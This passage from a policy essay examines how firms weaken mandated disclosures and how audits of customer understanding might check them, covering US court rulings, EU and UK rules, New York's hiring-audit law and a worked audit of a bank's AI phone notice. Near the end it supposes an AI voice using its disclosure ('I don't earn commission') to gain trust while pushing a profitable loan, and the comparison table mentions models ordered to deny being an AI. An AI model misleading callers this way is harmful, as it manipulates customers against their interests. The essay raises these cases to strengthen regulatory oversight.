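The retailers also called the subject controversial. Rakoff answered that a firm's dislike of a message does not make it controversial, and that algorithms are hardly more divisive than abortion, on which the appeals court had recently upheld a required disclosure. He added that retailers can still tell customers that algorithmic pricing is socially beneficial. That freedom helps the law survive in court, but it also lets a shop print "This is how we find you our best deals" next to the state's disclosure.

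Warnings that rely on emotion or size are less likely to pass the Zauderer test. In 2012 a court rejected picture warnings for American cigarette packets partly because the government admitted that their main purpose was to provoke negative feelings. Another appeals court accepted a revised set as factual in 2024. In 2019 an appeals court blocked a San Francisco rule that would have required health warnings to fill 20% of advertisements for sugary drinks. Evidence suggested that a warning half that size might work as well, so the city could not justify the burden. A regulator that wants a large notice therefore needs test results showing that a smaller one fails.

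The retailers have appealed. In the National Retail Federation's *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026), filed in January, they argue that the Zauderer test should not apply. The New York Attorney General filed the *Brief for Appellee* (2026) in February, and the privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief supporting the state. No ruling had emerged by early December 2026, and the notice is still required.

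The same appeals court has since indicated where the lenient test may no longer apply. In August 2026 it unanimously struck down a New York City law that made food delivery apps give restaurants their customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps' data unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the court objected to making the apps disclose information about their customers, not simply about their own services. New York's pricing notice is safer on this point because it describes the seller's own price, and a notice that says "You are talking to an AI" should be safer too.

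Bans on the underlying practice may face a stricter First Amendment test than disclosure rules do. On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked part of a New York law that stopped landlords from using certain software's recommendations to set rents. She treated the recommendations as commercial speech and called her decision a "close call" (Devlin, 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*). Devlin thinks her reasoning could threaten New York's One Fair Price Act, which would replace the pricing notice with a ban. The legislature passed that bill in June, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). If the bill becomes law, it may end the dispute over the notice before the appeals court rules.

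American courts are thus most lenient toward rules that require a short factual sentence, but these are also among the easiest rules for firms to weaken. Plain packaging did much better, but it restricts a company's own designs and would have to pass the stricter test.

### The rules compared

Putting a third party in control of a message does the most to stop a firm from hiding or rewording it, and Apple's prompt is the best evidence that this can work on a large scale. Fixed formats work almost as well when they also cover the message's position and surroundings. Neither stops a firm from seeking out careless customers or moving a cost to somewhere the notice doesn't cover. Only a general ban covers those methods, but a regulator must prove its case one design at a time. Lawmakers would do better to combine a fixed message on a neutral screen with a general ban than to rely on either alone.

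| Rule | What the firm can no longer do | What it can still do | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed words and format | Soften or pad the message | Vary anything the rule omits, add its own gloss, restructure prices | Strong for plain packaging, weak for words alone | Dates quickly and fits speech badly |
| Common icon | Invent a vague label | Shrink or fade it, add rival badges | Clearer labels tested better, but people miss faint ones | One sign must cover very different content |
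| Equal buttons | Make refusal harder to reach | Charge for refusal, ignore the answer, test position and timing | Good, from cookie experiments | No use where people have no choice |
| Timing and repetition | Separate the message from the decision, if the rule ties them together | Influence people between notices | One experiment on delay and some trials of reminders | Habituation |
| General ban (Article 25) | Rely on a loophole in a list of banned designs | Keep a design until a regulator proves its case | The fine against X | Slow, uncertain and limited to platforms |
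| Third-party prompt | Design the question and answers | Choose the moment and the screen before it, track by other means | About half of capable apps could no longer ask, and about 44% of users agree | Gives the platform power over its rivals |
| Disclosure built into the model | Order the model to deny being an AI | Soften the honest answer, use another model | Tests show the need, not yet the durability | Helps only people who ask |

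## Could audits of what people understand do better?

A firm that keeps testing its pages will probably find the gaps in a design rule. A performance standard instead sets a required result, such as the share of customers who must understand a fee, and lets the firm choose the method, but someone then has to measure the result.

### Noticing, understanding and choosing

Unchanged sales don't prove that a disclosure failed, because informed people may still choose the same thing. Suppose a pharmacy warns that a travel-sickness tablet causes drowsiness, and 95 in 100 customers buy it anyway because they plan to sleep on the plane. The warning has worked even though sales barely move. Changed behaviour doesn't prove success either. The rebate notices that Mercer and Taha tested changed people's choices by making the rebate more attractive.

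Auditors can also check whether people notice a message, though asking them whether they did is unreliable. The FTC's *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016), a staff summary of a workshop on testing methods, describes a study of a drug advertisement in which 80% of participants said they had read at least half of the risk information. Eye tracking showed that most had not read it. Asking people what the message said works better than asking whether they read it, and costs less than eye tracking.

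Auditors measure understanding by asking people to use the information. One American standard requires that at least 85% of test participants interpret a safety symbol correctly and that no more than 5% make a critical mistake about its meaning. The best design can depend on the task. In research described in the FTC summary, a label with plain nutrition facts worked best when people judged a single food, but a label that rated the food worked best when they chose between two.

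Passing a comprehension test doesn't guarantee a good decision. Gillis (2015), in *Putting Disclosure to the Test*, criticized the tests behind the European Union's investment fund documents and the American mortgage forms because people took the tests outside the conditions of a real transaction, and because the regulators wrongly assumed that better understanding leads directly to better decisions.

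Auditors can meet the first objection by questioning a firm's real customers instead of laboratory volunteers. The second objection is harder to answer. Willis cites an experiment in which business students who knew they should choose funds by cost still failed to do so. The Chrome warning, by contrast, led many more people to turn back, although about half still misunderstood the danger. An auditor who measured only understanding would have rated that warning poorly despite its effect on behaviour.

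### How much of the effect a firm removed

An auditor can use a reference version to separate a firm's influence from the limits of disclosure itself. The share of effect lost is one minus the ratio of the deployed version's effect to the reference version's effect, both measured against no disclosure.

In the earlier health warning example, 10% of people bought the product without a warning, 8% with the reference version and 9.3% with the firm's version. The reference version therefore cut purchases by 2 percentage points and the firm's version by only 0.7, so the firm's version lost 65% of the warning's effect (1 − 0.7/2). Informed people who still want the product do not distort this figure, because they buy under both versions.

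The calculation fails if the reference version has almost no effect, because it then divides by a number close to zero. That can easily happen, since regulators often issue notices without good evidence that they work. *How Effective are Federally Mandated Information Disclosures?*, a review of major American rules from 2008 to 2013, found that agencies seldom based disclosure requirements on scientific evidence.

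Sales data are also noisy. With 20,000 visitors in each of the three groups, the 65% estimate would have a margin of error of about 25 points. Only a large retailer can collect enough visitors to narrow that range. The auditor also has to show some visitors no warning, which would normally be illegal, so the regulator must authorize the experiment or run it on a mock website.

The same formula works for understanding. Suppose 20% of customers know about a fee without any notice, 80% know after seeing the reference version, and 45% know after seeing the firm's version. The firm has then removed 58% of the notice's effect (1 − 25/60).

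### Willis's performance standards

Willis would require that at least 80% of the customers who pay a fee knew it existed and how much it was when they took the step that incurred it. An auditor would survey a random sample of people who had just paid. A firm that fell short might have to refund some of the fees, and one that did well might go longer before its next test. She suggests keeping disclosure rules because standard formats help people compare products.

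This standard is stricter than it sounds because it covers only people who pay the fee. Suppose 1,000 customers are about to overdraw their accounts and 800 of them know about the fee. If three-quarters of those 800 avoid the fee by paying another way, 200 informed customers and 200 uninformed ones still pay it. Only half of the people who pay the fee knew about it, so the bank fails even though it informed 80% of its customers. It would have to inform about 94% of them to pass. The more the information changes people's choices, the larger the share of customers a firm must inform to meet the standard.

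Audits of what customers understand also address several tactics that wording rules miss. A bank could still use a chatty salesperson, a delay or a prominent tick, but it would lose money if customers ended up uninformed. Targeting careless customers would lower its score too.

When people don't want to study a product, or can't reasonably learn enough about it, Willis prefers a suitability standard, which asks whether the product fits the people who buy it. The closest existing model is the American process for allowing a prescription medicine to be sold over the counter. The maker first sells it without a prescription in a few places, and researchers check whether the buyers have the right symptoms, have no condition that makes the drug dangerous, and take it as directed. The FDA has rejected drugs that 24% of buyers chose wrongly and accepted drugs with an error rate of 5%, but it has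 not explained why it draws the line between those figures.

However, the drug trials take place before general sale, and companies have changed their advertising afterwards to leave out warnings. Willis would therefore repeat the trials while the drug is on the market.

### Where to set the pass mark

A regulator can test its own version of a disclosure in a laboratory and require firms to do at least as well with real customers. If the laboratory result is poor, the standard will be low. In one test of a bank privacy notice that regulators had designed, just over 40% of people could find the bank that shared less data and explain their choice correctly. A regulator could instead require each firm to match the industry's median, but that achieves little if only 5% of a typical bank's customers know about a fee.

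A firm that has a target for consumer understanding but little reason to hurry can take years to meet it. In 1973 the maker of Hawaiian Punch, an American fruit drink, settled with the FTC over advertising that suggested the drink was mostly juice. It agreed to educate consumers until 67% of all fruit-drink consumers, 80% of its prospective customers or 95% of its recent buyers knew that the drink contained less than 20% juice. The firm took ten years to reach the 67% target, and by then only about 70% of recent buyers knew.

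Willis thinks this is weak evidence about real performance standards, because the company lost nothing by being slow. Its main change had been to print on the package that the drink contained "not less than 11%" fruit juice. She points out that a firm under pressure could write a catchy jingle, run a contest to guess the juice content, or put in more juice.

### Three objections

Willis expects firms to try to pass the tests without improving customers' understanding. When American regulators first measured air pollution at ground level, factories built taller chimneys, and regulators had to change the calculation. A firm might teach customers to click "I agree" or memorize an answer. To prevent this, Willis would mix true statements with false ones and word some questions in the negative, so that a person who always says yes fails. She sees no great harm in customers sharing the answers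 online, since they would be learning about the product.

Standards could also lead firms to turn away people with less education, who tend to do worse on tests. Willis replies that existing disclosures already favour well-educated readers, and that hidden fees cost poorer customers the most. Regulators could test vulnerable customers separately.

Her reply is only partly convincing, because a firm can raise its score without teaching anyone. Suppose 750 of its 1,000 customers understand a fee. The firm then drops 100 customers, only 20 of whom understand the fee. Of the remaining 900, 730 understand it, so the firm's score rises from 75% to 81%. Being dropped may protect people from an overpriced loan, but it would harm those who lose a basic bank account. Regulators would have to watch whom firms turn away as well as how their remaining customers score.

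The third objection is that firms may stop inventing, because customers take time to understand anything new. Willis suggests letting a firm first meet a suitability standard, by selling the new product only to people it suits, and then a comprehension standard once the public knows the product better. She admits that performance standards could fail or prove very expensive, but wants to try them as an experiment from which regulators would at least learn what customers know. Regulators may still act slowly. They learned from market reports in 2003 that banks were selling risky mortgages to people who would soon be unable to pay, but they issued no guidance until 2006.

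### Auditing 400 customers

An audit that samples customers will sometimes fail a good firm and pass a bad one. Suppose the standard is 80% and the auditor questions 400 customers. Chance would typically move the result by about 2 points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 400). If the auditor failed every firm that scored below 80%, a firm whose true rate was exactly 80% would fail almost half the time.

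The auditor can allow for chance by failing a firm only if its score falls below about 76.7%, which is 1.645 standard errors below the 80% standard. A firm whose true score is exactly 80% then fails 5% of the time, and one whose true score is 74% fails about 89% of the time. The table shows how the chance of failing depends on the sample, with the cutoff adjusted so that a firm at 80% always has a 5% chance of failing.

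| Customers who really understand | 100 questioned | 400 questioned | 1,600 questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 77% | 20% | 45% | 90% |
| 74% | 45% | 89% | over 99% |
| 70% | 77% | over 99% | over 99% |

A firm that knows the rules might aim for 77% of customers to understand, since it would then pass a single audit of 400 customers more often than not. Over two audits, however, it would have a 69% chance of failing at least once. An honest firm at 80% would still have a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten yearly audits, so a first failure should lead to a second test, and only repeated failures should lead to heavy fines.

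The calculation depends on the auditor drawing the sample fairly. Willis proposes that firms pay for the audits but that auditors be assigned to them at random, because credit rating agencies in the years before the mortgage crisis favoured the firms that hired them. American housing officials once assigned home appraisers in rotation to avoid the same problem.

### Britain's Consumer Duty

Britain has gone part of the way towards a performance standard. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty took effect in July 2023 for financial products still on sale and in July 2024 for those no longer sold. It requires firms to communicate in a way that customers are likely to understand and that helps them make informed decisions. Firms must test important messages before sending them, where appropriate, and monitor the results afterwards.

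In its guidance, the regulator asks firms whether they use the same testing capabilities to help customers as they do to generate sales. A bank that runs A/B tests on the colour of a "buy" button can hardly say it has no way to find out whether customers noticed a fee.

But the Duty sets no pass mark. A bank chooses which messages to test, what to ask, whom to sample and what score is good enough. Its board must review the results at least once a year, but the bank doesn't have to publish them, so outsiders cannot compare banks. In the regulator's earlier savings trials, moving a box from the front page to the back appeared to remove its effect. A bank that tested both positions under the Duty should discover this, but only if it measured how many customers switched or remembered the rate, rather than whether they found the letter clear.

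The Duty gives the regulator grounds to ask for the tests, which is its main advantage over a rule on type size. It protects much less well against a bank that fills those tests with easy questions.

### Audits of the largest online services

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT was added to the list of these services on 31 August 2026. According to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026), the Commission classified it as a search engine and gave OpenAI four months to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing risks to minors and users' mental well-being.

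The classification matters for disclosures because Article 25, the Act's ban on manipulative design, covers online platforms but not search engines. ChatGPT's auditors will therefore not have to check its notices against that ban, though they could still examine the notices as a way of reducing risks, such as users relying too heavily on health answers. The first audits of the other services covered roughly their first year under the rules, so a comparable report on ChatGPT is unlikely before late 2027.

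The early reports don't suggest that such audits will measure understanding. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, focusing on rules about recommendations, minors and targeted advertising. Auditors at two large accounting firms had mostly used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure once.

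One rule requires platforms to let users change how the site recommends content. On Facebook, the auditors checked that the option existed and was easy to reach. On YouTube, they changed the setting and reported that the recommendations changed, without saying by how much. Neither report measured whether users understood the option. Another rule forbids targeted advertising to people a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Meta's auditors accepted the ages users had given, although children often lie about their age.

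Solarova and colleagues found that an auditor's candour could hurt a platform. TikTok's auditors said they could not get enough evidence about changes to its recommendation system over the whole audit period, and they reached a negative conclusion. YouTube's auditors said they had validated its method for separating minors from adults but gave no accuracy figures, and they reached a positive conclusion. The researchers saw only the public versions of the audit reports, and the confidential versions may contain better evidence.

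Platforms also change too quickly for a yearly inspection. A/B tests and retraining can alter a page days after an audit, and different users may see different versions on the same day. Solarova and colleagues propose simulated users that behave like real ones and record what the platform shows them. This would catch a notice that disappears for some groups, but simulated users can't show whether people understand the notice, so an audit of disclosures would also need to question people.

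Platforms choose and pay their auditors, which creates the conflict of interest that Willis wants to avoid. The law also doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), which proposes a toolkit for assessing risks to fundamental rights, argues that without shared standards, the credibility of these audits depends on how transparently auditors turn tests into evidence.

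The Act's powers over data may be more useful. Regulators can require a listed service to explain how it designs and tests its algorithms, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to request internal data to study risks to society. A researcher could ask for the results of tests on a safety notice, but would first have to know enough about the tests to describe them in the request.

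### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's hiring law is a warning about letting firms decide the scope of their own audits. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, post a summary online and notify candidates. The audit checks how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, not what candidates understand, but like other disclosure rules, the law depends on people finding and using the information.

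In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice, including 11 that had posted both. Even among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The students could not have found notices that employers sent only to applicants.

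Those figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement, for example by counting for more than any other factor. An employer that says it gives more weight to interviews has no duty to audit its software, even if another employer must audit the same software. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. Outsiders can't check these decisions, so they can't tell from a missing audit whether an employer broke the law. The researchers call this "null compliance".

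The published results also looked suspiciously good. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed in a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of that threshold.

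Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a bad result doesn't violate it. But publishing one could help someone sue for discrimination, so a firm may find it safer to break the posting rule, which carries a fine of up to $1,500 a day. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also give auditors a lot of discretion over what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, and let them leave out some historical data if they disclose the omission.

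The number of published audits later grew. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 116 by early November 2024, but it was very hard to locate them and extract the results. The city had not set up a central collection.

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. Three-quarters of test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department.

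The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department also has more staff, a research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. In November it was working on a proposed rule about AI chatbots. These changes may improve enforcement, but employers can still decide that the hiring law doesn't cover them.

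Audits of disclosures should cover every firm above a certain size that must show the notice, and the regulator should hold the results. If firms can decide whether to be audited and whether to publish the results, the public will mostly see good scores.

### Making firms keep their test results

Firms already have much of the evidence an auditor needs, such as Amazon's tests of clearer Prime pages. Willis observes that regulators see such data only occasionally, through surveys, news reports and complaints.

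Credit Karma must keep its test records for five years, and a general rule could extend that duty to any experiment on a page that carries a mandated disclosure. Firms would need to keep a picture of every variant, including the rejected ones, the number of people who saw each, all the results they measured and their reason for picking the winner. An investigator could then see whether a firm kept rejecting variants that made a warning clearer.

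The DETOUR Act, a bill that two American senators introduced in 2019, would have gone further by making online services with more than 100 million users tell the public at least every 90 days about experiments meant to increase engagement or purchases. It did not become law. Public summaries would alert researchers to experiments, but one that said only "we tested the checkout page" would reveal little, and a detailed one could help competitors. Confidential logs that a regulator can demand would be more useful and less burdensome for firms.

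A serious weakness of a duty to keep records is that firms can respond by not learning things. *Null Compliance* describes how firms under environmental and health regulation deliberately avoid measurements that could expose them to lawsuits. Similarly, a team could record sales for each variant but never ask what customers understood, and its logs would be complete without containing a damaging survey.

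Regulators could prevent this by requiring at least one measure of understanding whenever a firm tests a page with a mandated disclosure. They could also offer a limited safe harbour, so that a firm that finds a problem, reports it and fixes it within, say, 60 days pays no penalty for having found it. A firm that kept the page as it was would lose that protection. Together, these rules would let honest teams measure understanding without creating evidence against their employer, and would make it harder for others to claim they did not know about a problem.

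Logs would still miss firms that copy a competitor's winning design or use published research. They are most useful for showing what a firm knew, whereas customer surveys can reveal harm that nobody at the firm measured.

### An audit for a chatbot notice

A bank phone line answered by a synthetic voice would be a better subject for an audit than a website's chat window. People may recognize a chatbot in a chat window without a notice telling them, as 98% did in the British experiment on political persuasion.

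The regulator first writes a reference notice, such as "You are talking to an AI, not a person", to be spoken slowly at the start of the call. The bank's phone assistant quickly says, "Hi, I'm Sophie, the bank's AI, how can I help?" For three months, the phone system gives a small random share of callers the reference notice and an equal share no notice. Article 50 requires a notice, so the regulator would need legal permission to withhold it, or could use paid volunteers who call a test line.

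An independent auditor then picks 400 completed calls from each group, contacts the callers within an hour, and asks whether they spoke to a person or a machine and when they realized it. The auditor also asks some callers who spoke to human staff, so that people who always answer "a machine" do not raise the bank's score.

| What callers heard | Knew they were talking to AI |
|---|---|
| No notice | 50% |
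| The bank's notice | 70% |
| The reference notice | 90% |

In this invented result, the bank has removed half of the notice's effect (1 − 20/40). That estimate has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is more precise with 1,200 callers than the estimate in the sales example was with 60,000 shoppers. Without the group that heard no notice, the auditor could still say that the share of callers informed was 20 points lower with the bank's version than with the reference version.

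The bank could try to pass the audit without informing customers in time, by having the voice say "Remember, I'm an AI" at the end of every call, just before the auditor rings. Asking customers when they realized they were talking to an AI would help a little, but memory is unreliable, so the auditor should also interrupt some calls just before the customer agrees to buy something. The bank could also improve its notice only while it expects an audit, as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions only when their software detected a test. The auditor can make that much harder by choosing calls after they have ended, from unannounced periods.

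The bank could also exploit low response rates. If only one caller in ten answers the auditor, those who do may be unusually attentive, so the bank would benefit from making the survey tedious or easy to mistake for a scam. The auditor should therefore run the survey, pay people for their time and check whether older callers or those with limited English are missing. As in New York, the bank might also argue that the rule does not apply, in this case because the voice is so obviously artificial that no notice is needed. But half of the group that heard no notice did not know the voice was artificial, which would refute that argument.

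Audits would have the most trouble catching a bank that uses the AI disclosure itself to win trust. The voice could say, "I'm an AI, so I don't earn commission and have no reason to push you." Every caller would then correctly tell the auditor that they had spoken to an AI, and many would trust the recommendation more, although the bank may have instructed the system to sell its most profitable loan. Auditors could expose this by asking callers who benefits from the advice, but Article 50 requires the bank to reveal only that the caller is talking to a machine.
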